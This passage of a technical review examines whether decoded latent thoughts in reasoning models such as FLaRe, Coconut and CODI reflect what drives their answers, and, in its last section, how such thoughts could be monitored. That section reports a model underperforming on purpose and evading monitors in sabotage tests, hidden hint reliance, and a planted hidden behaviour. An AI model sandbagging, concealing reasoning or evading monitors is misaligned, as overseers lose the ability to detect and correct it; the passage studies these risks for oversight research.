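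The test also can't show which part of the thought mattered. A correct thought for Ann's twin contains both the 16 and the 19. The answer reader might copy the 19, or it might add the 3 from the question to the 16. The test counts both as following the thought, although the intermediate result matters only in the second case. The test doesn't use the decoder, so its result isn't yet evidence about the decoded text.

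### Replacing the thought

Ouali and colleagues also replaced FLaRe's thoughts on the ordinary test questions and measured direct accuracy.

| Thought available to the answer reader | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 55.3% | 59.1% |
| The average thought | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| None | 40.6% | 39.3% |
| Another question's | 5.9% | 21.6% |

The average thought is the same for every question, so it holds no information about any particular one. Accuracy is still seven or eight points higher with it than with no thought. The model always had a thought in training, and leaving it out probably disrupts the reader for reasons unrelated to content. The drop from 55.3% to 40.6% is therefore larger than the contribution of the thought's content. Compared with the average thought, the content adds 7.9 points after the first stage and 11.8 after both.

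With another question's thought, accuracy after the first stage falls to 5.9%, far below the 40.6% that the model reaches with no thought. Evidently the reader doesn't switch to using the question alone when the thought is irrelevant. This alone doesn't prove that the answer follows the thought's content, since unsuitable vectors could just disrupt the reader. But disruption can't be the whole explanation, because in the twin test the model often gives the specific wrong number expected if the answer follows the thought.

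### Why answers followed less after self-training

FLaRe's second stage, in which the model trains on its own generated thoughts, raised direct accuracy but made its answers less likely to follow injected thoughts. On the pairs that the model answers correctly, the share of answers that followed the injected thought fell from 91.4% to 76.1%. Across all 824 pairs, the model kept the original answer on about 52 more than before. When given another question's thought, it answered 21.6% correctly, up from 5.9%.

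Ouali and colleagues conclude that the model relies a little more on the question after self-training. It seems to have become better at overriding a thought that conflicts with the question. It is no better at solving problems from the question alone, since its accuracy with no thought didn't improve.

The answer loss in the second stage probably teaches the reader to use the question to correct bad thoughts. If a rollout for Ann's problem produces a thought with 16 and 19, the loss still rewards an answer of 21. The reader gets less practice at correcting thoughts in the first stage, because its training thoughts there come from noisy versions of correct codes. Overriding bad thoughts improves accuracy, but it makes a mistake in the decoded text less informative about the answer.

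Part of the fall to 76.1% may come from a change in which pairs count. Ouali and colleagues treat an injected thought as correct if the model answered the twin correctly with it. But a model that can override bad thoughts may answer the twin correctly despite a wrong thought, which then can't lead to the twin's answer when injected. This would lower the percentage even if the model treated good thoughts exactly as before, though it would still mean that more correct answers come from somewhere other than the thought.

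When the edit changed an intermediate result, such as Ann's 18 becoming 16, the answer followed the thought 44.1% of the time after either stage, so the small overall fall from 39.7% to 37.3% must come from pairs where the edited number is used only in the last step. Suppose the twin keeps Ann at 9 but changes 3 years from now to 4, so that its thought contains 18 and 22. A reader that takes the 18 from the thought and the 3 from the original question answers 21. The test counts this as keeping the original answer, although the reader used the thought.

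### Reading the intermediate results

Ouali and colleagues checked whether the decoded thoughts contained every intermediate result of the reference solution and its final answer, in the right order. For Ann's problem, the decoded chain has to contain 18 and then 21.

Coconut, CODI and PCCoT have no decoder, so Ouali and colleagues read their thoughts through the language model's output layer. This layer normally turns the model's final internal state into a probability for each possible next token. The thoughts are states of the same kind, so the layer can also show which token each thought is closest to. A FLaRe code, however, belongs to the autoencoder's separate space, which the output layer was not trained to decode.

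| Method | All values in order |
|---|---|
| FLaRe, both stages | 48.6% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 46.0% |
| CODI | 38.5% |
| Coconut | 19.1% |
| PCCoT | 7.8% |
| Answer-only model with six pause positions | 3.8% |

Random values of the same length matched at most 0.3% of the time, so the readings do contain information about the problem. The comparison between methods is uneven. FLaRe's decoder can supply a missing 18 by itself, whereas the output layer gives only one token per thought and can't. But FLaRe's values had to match exactly, while the other methods only had to match the first token of each number. CODI's 38.5% is high for a method that wasn't trained to be readable.

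The strict order also counts some good reasoning as a failure. After both stages, 62.6% of FLaRe's thoughts decode to the right answer, so for at least 14% of the questions, the decoded text has the right answer but not all the reference values. Some of these chains may take another valid route, such as the single step 9 × 2 + 3 = 21, which leaves out the intermediate value 18. Others may contain errors. Even a chain with every value in order could come from a thought that had no effect on the answer.

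### Comparing the text and the answer

Ouali and colleagues therefore combined the two tests. They took the pairs whose edit changes an intermediate result, decoded the injected thought, and checked whether the text shows the twin's values and whether the answer matches the twin's. The last two columns below are ratios calculated from their figures.

| Method | Text shows the twin's values | Answer follows | Both | Follows when shown | Follows when not shown |
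|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, first stage | 81.0% | 44.1% | 40.5% | 50% | 19% |
| FLaRe, both stages | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% | 51% | 12% |
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% | 65% | 32% |
| PCCoT | 32.7% | 34.9% | 13.5% | 41% | 32% |
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% | 14% | 5% |

Ouali and colleagues report that when FLaRe's answer follows the twin, the decoded text shows the twin's values more than 90% of the time. For CODI and PCCoT the figure is about 40%, so most of their dependence on the thought does not show up in what the output layer decodes. But FLaRe's text shows the twin's values on 81% of all pairs, so its figure would be high even if the text and the answer were unrelated. In that case, the text would show the twin's values and the answer would follow the twin on about 36% of pairs, compared with the actual 41%.

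Someone who reads decoded text needs the reverse percentage, which is how often the answer is 19 when the text shows a 16. For FLaRe, this happens about half the time. That is still far more often than when the text lacks the twin's values, so the text and the answer are clearly related. CODI does better by this measure, at 65%, although its thoughts show the twin's values on only a quarter of the pairs.

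The test compares the model's answer with the correct answer to the twin, not with the end of the decoded chain. A failure rate of one half therefore doesn't mean that half of the decoded texts are misleading. Ouali and colleagues explain that in most of the mismatches, the twin's thought goes wrong after the value in question. For example, the text might read 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 20, and the model might answer 20. The test would record a failure because the correct answer is 19, even though the text matches the model's answer.

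Successes are ambiguous too, because a good thought for the twin contains both the 16 and the 19, so the text can show the 16 while the reader copies the 19. The joint test shows that readable values and the model's answers tend to go together, which is more than LaDiR's examples show. It doesn't show that the answer depends on the particular values in the text.

### Removing thoughts from other latent methods

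Ouali and colleagues designed these probes themselves, and FLaRe beats the other latent methods on all of their main measures. They took some care with the comparison, using public versions of the competing models and reproducing those models' reported accuracies to within half a point. They also reported that FLaRe's answers follow its thoughts less after self-training. Still, CODI's 65% shows that the choice of measure matters.

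Three critical studies of latent reasoning, run by other groups in 2026, examined Coconut, CODI and Soft Thinking. None of these methods generates its thoughts by diffusion, so the results don't transfer directly to FLaRe or LaDiR. But they show how a thought can look like reasoning when the answer hardly depends on it.

The clearest case is ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented categories. For example, given that every dax is a wug, every wug is a blicket and Rex is a dax, the model must decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. Coconut's designers created ProsQA to require search, and interpreted Coconut's thoughts as exploring several paths at once. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) trained Coconut versions of four pretrained models on ProsQA and found that removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one point. When they read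 the thoughts of a GPT-2 version through the output layer, the final answer dominated from the start. In a model that writes out its reasoning, the next step dominated at first, and the final answer did so only at the end.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on a simpler version of the task, and these needed their thoughts to solve most of the puzzles. A two-layer model solved 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. Its thoughts put more probability on the correct next step but left some for the alternatives, as one would expect from a search. A twelve-layer model, as deep as the pretrained GPT-2, solved 91.2% with its thoughts and 34.1% without them. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the shortcut in the pretrained models, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that pretraining or fine-tuning encourages it. FLaRe also starts from a pretrained model,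 but the twin test shows that it doesn't rely on the question alone.

Soft Thinking requires no extra training and feeds the model a weighted mixture of token embeddings, which could in principle represent several continuations at once. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced each mixture they tested with its single most probable token. In the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ, the internal states barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. The mixtures were often already close to a single token, so the replacement changed the input little.

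Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, stopped Coconut and CODI before they had used all six of their thoughts. On ProsQA and a similar logic task, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six. Models with explicit chains needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. On arithmetic, the latent models needed at least some of their thoughts.

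They also trained models that could answer immediately, after an explicit chain or after latent thoughts. With the training data now equal, latent thoughts improved accuracy on the logic tasks by at most 0.3 points over immediate answers. On arithmetic, they added 5.9 points for CODI based on GPT-2, but in the other three cases the two differed by at most 2.4 points. The apparent benefit of latent reasoning on the logic tasks therefore came mostly from training on reasoning chains, not from the thoughts generated at inference.

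*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) adds controls that separate the effect of Coconut's feedback from that of its training curriculum. One control keeps the curriculum but replaces the fed-back states with learned pause tokens, whose input is the same for every question. Another keeps the feedback but sometimes trains on curriculum stages out of order. All models in the table are based on GPT-2 small.

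| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, curriculum out of order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's loss of 28 points on arithmetic seems to conflict with the twin test, in which its answers followed the injected thought only 7.3% of the time. The different base models may explain part of this, but the two tests also measure different things. A model may need the extra positions to finish a calculation that draws on the question, even if the states it feeds back don't determine the result. For example, removing pause tokens lowers the score by five points, although they add no information about the question.

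Removal can also miss a real influence. The Coconut version with the mixed-up curriculum did better on arithmetic without its thoughts, but that doesn't mean the thoughts were idle when present. Aswal and colleagues tested this by running each model on a different question and restoring selected internal states from the original run. They measured the effect as

$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{original}} \,\|\, P_{\text{restored}})}{\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{original}} \,\|\, P_{\text{other}})},$$

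where each $P$ is the model's distribution over output tokens, and the KL terms are averages over the answer. A value of 1 means that restoring the states brings back the original output completely, and 0 means that it has no effect. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together had the strongest effect in both Coconut versions and in CODI. On ProsQA it had none.

Aswal and colleagues then looked for the directions in each thought to which the loss was most sensitive. Deleting the thought's component along those directions lowered arithmetic accuracy in every model, while deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect. On ProsQA, deletion was harmless, but strongly amplifying the sensitive directions in Coconut changed more answers than amplifying random ones. They conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree and is concentrated in a small part of the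 vector. A decoder might depend mostly on other parts of the vector. Because their interventions can push a model into states it would never reach on its own, they treat influence as necessary evidence of a mechanism, but not proof.

### Readable values as evidence

The same controls weaken the case for readable thoughts. Aswal and colleagues found intermediate results more often in the model with pause tokens than in CODI, even though CODI was far more accurate. The pause-token model also reproduced the ProsQA pattern that Coconut's designers had interpreted as a search. Readable values therefore can't show that a particular method of latent reasoning produced the answer. Aswal and colleagues recommend treating latent thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

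FLaRe's test of values in order also has a control of this kind, the answer-only model that scored 3.8%. But that model never trained on reasoning chains, whereas the pause-token model of Aswal and colleagues went through Coconut's whole curriculum. The low score shows that not every model would give such readings, but training on chains could still make intermediate results readable whether or not the answer needs them.

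Dilgren and Wiegreffe are more optimistic about reading thoughts on arithmetic, where the models do use them. They took the ten tokens closest to each thought and searched backwards from the answer for a complete correct solution, requiring each operand to appear before its result or come from the question. The search succeeded for 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. Solutions borrowed from other problems were found only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five tries per problem, so the search wasn't simply finding chance matches.

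These results depend heavily on the numbers in the question. When those numbers could not be used as operands, the success rate on correctly answered problems fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models. Those three models' thoughts mostly held results, such as the 18 in Ann's chain, rather than the 9 and the 2 that produce it.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the reasoning without a reference solution. They assumed that the top number in each thought was the result of a step, listed the calculations that could produce it, and tested each one by editing the question. If the 18 stands for 9 × 2, changing Ann's age to 8 should turn it into 16. For Coconut based on GPT-2, they found a complete chain for 93% of correctly answered problems when one successful edit out of three was enough, and for 67% when all three had to succeed. They tested only 460 problems, because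 the method works only when the numbers are all different and each fits in a single token.

This procedure changes the question and checks whether the thought changes as expected, whereas the twin test keeps the question fixed and checks whether changing the thought changes the answer. A thought could pass the first check and fail the second if the model calculates the 16 but doesn't use it to produce the answer, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the answer depends on the chains they recover.

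The method also works much less well when the model's answer is wrong. For Coconut based on GPT-2, the share of problems with a complete chain was up to 62 percentage points lower among wrong answers than among correct ones. A missing chain can therefore be a sign that an answer is wrong, but it doesn't show what the mistake was.

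## What decoding leaves out and how it could be checked

The best version of FLaRe's autoencoder reproduces 99.1% of held-out chains word for word, a figure that can be checked against the original chains. A generated thought has no original text to compare with the decoder's output. If the decoder turns the thought into two equations, they may include values that the thought did not determine or leave out content that it contained.

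### What the decoder adds

Ouali and colleagues call the decoded reading "more forgiving" than the direct one. Their decoder is a 3-billion-parameter language model that can use the tokens it has already written, so it can turn a thought that is only close to a valid code into a well-formed chain. The autoencoder's training data probably strengthen this effect, because they include only chains that end in the reference answer and so gave the decoder almost no examples of bad reasoning.

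The decoder can't repair everything, and more than a third of FLaRe's finished thoughts decode to a wrong answer. The symbolic route also works without the question. Numbers and operations that come from the question are therefore better evidence about the thought than calculated results, which the decoder can supply itself.

The prose route lacks this safeguard because it also uses the question. A list of equations is therefore better for finding out what the thought contains, though prose is easier to follow.

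Both routes can only produce text like their training chains. If a thought represented doubt about whether the question makes sense, FLaRe's decoder would still write calculations on the symbolic route, because it has never learned to express doubt there. There is little reason to expect such content in FLaRe, since the flow loss pulls every thought towards the code of a worked solution. But we can't use such a limited decoder to confirm that the content is absent.

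### What the decoder ignores

Training with corruption makes the decoder return the same chain for all the codes in a region, but the answer reader may respond to differences between those codes.

FLaRe's answer reader also trains on imperfect codes, which should make it less sensitive to small differences. Its training noise is milder than the decoder's, however. In the noisiest case the reader gets 0.7 parts code to 0.3 parts noise. If the code has unit variance, the signal is then 5.4 times as strong as the noise (0.49 to 0.09). The decoder's noisy codes have a ratio of just 0.96 (0.49 to 0.51). There is a range of detail, then, that the decoder must learn to do without and the reader could learn to use. (The reader also trains on endpoint estimates, whose errors are harder to compare with random noise.)

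Information theory puts a ceiling on how much content can get through the decoder's noise. For one number with unit variance, multiplied by 0.7 and mixed with noise of variance 0.51, the ceiling is

$$C = \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{0.49}{0.51}\right) \approx 0.49 \text{ bits}.$$

A FLaRe code has 4,096 numbers, which together can hold about 2,000 bits. A typical chain has 21 tokens. Each takes at most 17 bits to specify from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the chain needs at most about 360 bits. The true figure is much lower because most tokens are digits and operators. Even a chain of 35 tokens, longer than 90% of FLaRe's chains, needs no more than about 600 bits. A second copy of a final answer below 10,000 would take about 13 bits.

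The 2,000 bits are a loose upper bound, because reaching it would require an ideal coding scheme, which an autoencoder is unlikely to learn. If dropout also removes 40% of the numbers, the bound falls to about 1,200 bits. The calculation also assumes unit variance, but Ouali and colleagues add the noise before they rescale the codes, and they don't report the variance at that point. With a variance of one quarter, the bound would be about 640 bits, and with a variance above one it would be higher than 2,000. The bound also covers only content that survives this noise. Half of the training codes received no noise, and the answer reader's input at inference has none added, so the codes could also carry finer details.

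So the code has room for content that the text doesn't show, but the calculation doesn't show whether it holds any. Some evidence suggests that it holds little. Extra detail makes a code harder to generate, as FLaRe's 32-slot version showed. Ouali and colleagues also trained an autoencoder in which the first eight slots of a 16-slot code are the same as the 8-slot code. The extra slots raised reconstruction by only 0.4 points, from 98.7%, and held what the paper describes as a weak residual of the first eight.

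That evidence is about codes made from text, and about how hard it is for the denoiser to generate large amounts of detail. Thirteen bits would be very little extra for it to generate. If the answer loss favoured a second copy of the answer that only the reader can use, neither the 32-slot result nor the nested code would rule that copy out.

### What never reaches the code

A decoded thought is never a full record of how the model got its answer. In each denoising step, a whole language model processes the question and the noisy state, and a small output network turns its final internal states into a velocity. Anything the model computes that does not affect the velocity is lost when the step ends. The answer reader also does its own computation on the question and the finished thought, and it can solve many problems without being given a thought.

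The sampler limits how much computation can stay hidden, because it passes only the state from one step to the next and supplies the question and noise level afresh each time. A calculation too long for one pass through the model has to store its intermediate results in the state, where an observer could at least look for them. This is not very reassuring for school arithmetic, because FLaRe's direct answers are almost as accurate after one step as after 20. Nearly all the problems the model can solve seem to need no more than one denoising step and the answer pass.

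Written reasoning has the same gap. For safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) recommends that developers measure what a model can do without its chain of thought and establish that it can't cause a catastrophe in a single forward pass. FLaRe's accuracy scores with no thought and with a one-step thought are measurements of that kind, on a harmless task.

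### Four checks on the decoded text

The simplest check for missing content is a round trip. Let $D$ be the decoder, $E$ the encoder, and $A(Q, z)$ the answer that the reader gives to question $Q$ with thought $z$. Decode the thought, encode the resulting text, and compare

$$A(Q, z) \quad \text{with} \quad A\big(Q,\, E(D(z))\big).$$

The second code contains only what the text supports. If the answer is no longer 21, the reader was using a feature of the thought that is missing from the text.

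The answer may stay the same after the round trip only because the reader can get 21 from the question. Using the twin's thought avoids this problem. If Ann's question with the twin's thought gives 19, it should also give 19 with the re-encoded version of that thought. A changed answer may be an improvement, since FLaRe's thoughts decode to the right answer more often than the reader gives it, and a clean copy of the thought could correct some misreadings. The test should therefore count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

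Ouali and colleagues could already run this check, because FLaRe's second training stage decodes thoughts and re-encodes them as training targets. They report how these targets affect accuracy, but not whether individual answers stay the same after the round trip. For Cosmos, Meshchaninov and colleagues measured how far a code moves in a round trip, but Cosmos generates prose and has no answer reader to test.

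A second check is to vary the thought while keeping its decoded text fixed. This involves making many slightly altered copies of a thought, keeping those that still decode to the same chain, and recording how often the reader's answer changes. A high rate would mean that the answer depends on differences the decoder discards. Random alterations would probably not be enough, because Aswal and colleagues found that the influence of Coconut's and CODI's thoughts is concentrated in a few directions. The altered copies should include changes along the directions that affect the answer most.

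There seem to be no published results of this kind for LaDiR or FLaRe. Lemercier and colleagues did the reverse with DiLaDiff, decoding one code several times and comparing the texts. Ouali and colleagues came a little closer with FLaRe when they generated 16 thoughts per question and counted the different answers among them.

| FLaRe, 16 thoughts per question | Different answers in the decoded text | Different answers from the reader |
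|---|---|---|
| First stage | 3.41 | 2.68 |
| Both stages | 2.89 | 1.93 |

The decoded texts disagree with each other more than the reader's answers do, so some thoughts must have texts that end in different numbers but still lead to the same direct answer. In those cases the texts show a difference that did not affect the answer, perhaps because the reader used the question to correct a bad thought. This failure is the opposite of the one the fixed-text check looks for, and self-training appears to have made it more common.

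A third approach is to train several decoders on the same frozen encoder, starting from different language models. If one decoder outputs 18 for a thought and another outputs 16, the thought probably doesn't determine the value. Agreement on the 18 is weaker evidence that the thought contains it, because both decoders may have calculated it, so the comparison is most useful for the 9 and the 2. Ouali and colleagues trained decoders of two sizes, but each was trained together with its own encoder, so the decoders don't share a latent space. FLaRe's symbolic and prose routes share one, but a disagreement between them would be hard to interpret because only the prose route receives the question.

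The fourth option changes the system instead of testing it. If the final answer comes only from the decoded text, the text can't leave out anything the answer depends on. The gaps the decoder fills also stop being misleading, because the next equation uses the 18 that the decoder writes. LaDiR works this way on Countdown. In FLaRe, answering from the text would raise accuracy but, with 20 denoising steps, roughly double the time per question from 461 to 959 milliseconds. With five steps, accuracy from the text is 60.8%, and adding the same decoding time brings the total to about 630 milliseconds.

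Even the five-step version would take more than twice as long as writing an explicit chain. A compromise that needs less computation would be to answer directly, decode a sample of thoughts in the background, and flag those whose text ends in a different number from the direct answer.

### Models that put activations into words

Other researchers have trained language models to describe the internal states of a model that has no latent code, and their work shows how much can be concluded from a successful round trip. The best-known example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation (the vector at one layer and one token position) and writes a few paragraphs about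 it. The reconstructor tries to produce the original vector from those paragraphs alone. According to Anthropic, where the method was developed, researchers use reconstruction accuracy because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so they can't check a description directly.

Training starts with summaries of the text that led up to each activation, because otherwise the verbaliser writes nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. The share of the activations' variance that the reconstructor recovers rises from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8.

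The NLA's descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, and this led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the described content affects the output. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, changed related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activation made it write about a mouse, though the steering worked only about half of the time.

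A similar edit could show whether FLaRe's reader uses the intermediate result or just copies the last number, which the twin test leaves open. One could change the first equation of Ann's chain to 9 × 2 = 16, leave the second as 18 + 3 = 21, and encode the result. An answer of 19 would suggest that the reader used the intermediate value, since 16 + 3 = 19, while 21 would suggest that it used the last number or the question. FLaRe's encoder might undo the edit, because it has learned to give damaged chains the codes of correct ones. Decoding the new code would show whether the 16 is still there.

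The main weakness of NLAs is that they invent content, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty may name a king the text never mentions. They found that false claims usually still fit the text's theme, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how common the problem is by having a language model split each description into single claims and compare them with the source text. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. However, a second language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the source text from ten candidates at least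 96% of the time. For a source that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reconstructor could still learn something from them.

Lek and colleagues then retrained NLAs for three models and followed them through training. As reconstruction improved, a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects also rose, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Some of the claims counted as unsupported might correctly report something that the model inferred but the source doesn't state, though this wouldn't explain invented names.

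Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. NLAs scale the activation $H$ and its reconstruction to length 1 and penalise the squared distance between them. For a description $x$, the lowest average penalty that any reconstructor can reach is

$$2 - 2\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[H \mid x]\big\|.$$

When a description is scored by a single guess at the activation, only the average of the activations that fit the description matters. Suppose the activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The average is zero and the penalty is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the penalty is still 2. Lek and colleagues replaced the single guess with a denoiser that receives a noisy activation along with the description. "Horizontal" then helps, because the denoiser can rule out the vertical candidates. NLAs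 trained this way kept much of the gain in useful information, with a smaller increase in invented claims and fewer writing defects.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether an NLA's own reconstructor, given an activation and two descriptions, would rank the correct one higher. This setup should favour the NLA, since its two parts trained together. The reconstructor succeeded in all 320 comparisons where the wrong description was of an activation from another conversation. It succeeded in 60.2% of 35 cases where the wrong description was fluent and differed in one false claim (standard error 6.7 points; chance is 50%). The test covers one NLA and few closely matched false descriptions, but it offers a plausible reason for the invented details, which is that training never requires a description to rule out a similar false one.

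FLaRe's decoder has better training in this respect because its autoencoder starts and ends with text, so the decoder loses accuracy whenever it writes 16 for a chain that contains 18. An NLA starts and ends with a vector, and the text in the middle has no correct version. FLaRe's advantage applies to codes made from real chains, and it becomes less certain the further a generated thought is from any such code. Denamganaï's close rivals would be easy to build here. One could encode Ann's chain and the chain with 8 × 2 = 16, then measure which code is closer to the generated thought. If the thought is about equally far from both, the decoder's choice of 18 is weak evidence that the thought encodes 18.

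NLAs could also complement the decoder. They work on activations inside the language model, so in principle they could describe computation that happens during a denoising step but never reaches the code, and they aren't limited to equations. But their descriptions would still include invented details.

### Overseeing a model that reasons in vectors

Much of the interest in reading a model's thoughts comes from AI safety. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations call written reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. A person or another model can check the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Latent reasoning removes the text needed for this check. *A Concrete Roadmap* considers training another model to translate unreadable reasoning into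 text, and a decoder like LaDiR's or FLaRe's is a translator of this kind.

Explicit chains of thought are not a perfect standard either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model at the time, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. The overview concludes that auditors also need methods that don't rely on the chain of thought.

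Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times (Fortune, 2026). The safety experts Fortune quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the idea so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning. A looped model has no decoder of its own, so LaDiR and FLaRe, which do, at least offer more to examine.

Experiments can test whether a decoder helps a monitor. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) did this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* with two latent methods that don't use diffusion, CODI and SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT adds to CODI a decoder that learns to write each reasoning step from the corresponding thought. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1020, and fine-tuned the models to use them. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with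 the hint and a different answer without it. The hints were always correct, so a monitor couldn't detect reliance by looking for wrong answers.

The table gives the results for SIM-CoT on arithmetic. The score is the probability that the monitor rates a case of reliance higher than a case without it, so 0.5 is chance. SVAMP tests whether monitors trained on GSM8K work on different problems. (The GSM8K column is calculated from the SVAMP scores and the reported differences.)

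| What the monitor uses | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| The model's written answer | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Text from the trained decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Thoughts read through the output layer | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Activations at the answer | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The trained decoder was barely more useful than the answer alone on GSM8K and less useful on SVAMP. Its text was noisy and repetitive. It was worse on commonsense questions, where every thought decoded to some variation on "People". A classifier trained on the activations was the best monitor for most tasks and models, but it did little better than chance for SIM-CoT on a new set of commonsense questions.

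With explicit chains, arithmetic gave monitors an obvious clue. When the model relied on the hint, its answer contradicted the last step of its chain 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. FLaRe might offer a similar clue if its decoded chain ended in one number and its answer was another. But FLaRe's chain and answer also disagree for reasons unrelated to the hint, and if the hint influenced the thought as well as the answer, both could match the hinted number.

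SIM-CoT's decoder works on one thought at a time, in a latent space not shaped by an autoencoder, so its poor results may not apply to LaDiR or FLaRe. Ferreira and colleagues also trained the SIM-CoT models to use hints, and nothing in the training rewarded concealment. They cite one study closer to deception, in which Ramjee (2026) planted a hidden behaviour in a model similar to Coconut. A classifier on the model's thoughts detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked harmless.

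There seems to be no published test of LaDiR or FLaRe with a model that has a reason to mislead. Such a test would need a model with a known hidden behaviour, so that researchers can count how often each method detects it. It should compare the decoded text, the answer after a round trip and a classifier on the thoughts. A harmless-looking chain from such a model would be weak evidence with the present decoders, because these decoders have learned to write little besides worked solutions. Ferreira and colleagues suggest a different design, which reserves some of the latent slots and trains them directly to be monitorable. They also ask whether the signal in the activations would survive reinforcement learning, since earlier work found that training against a monitor can make written reasoning less revealing.
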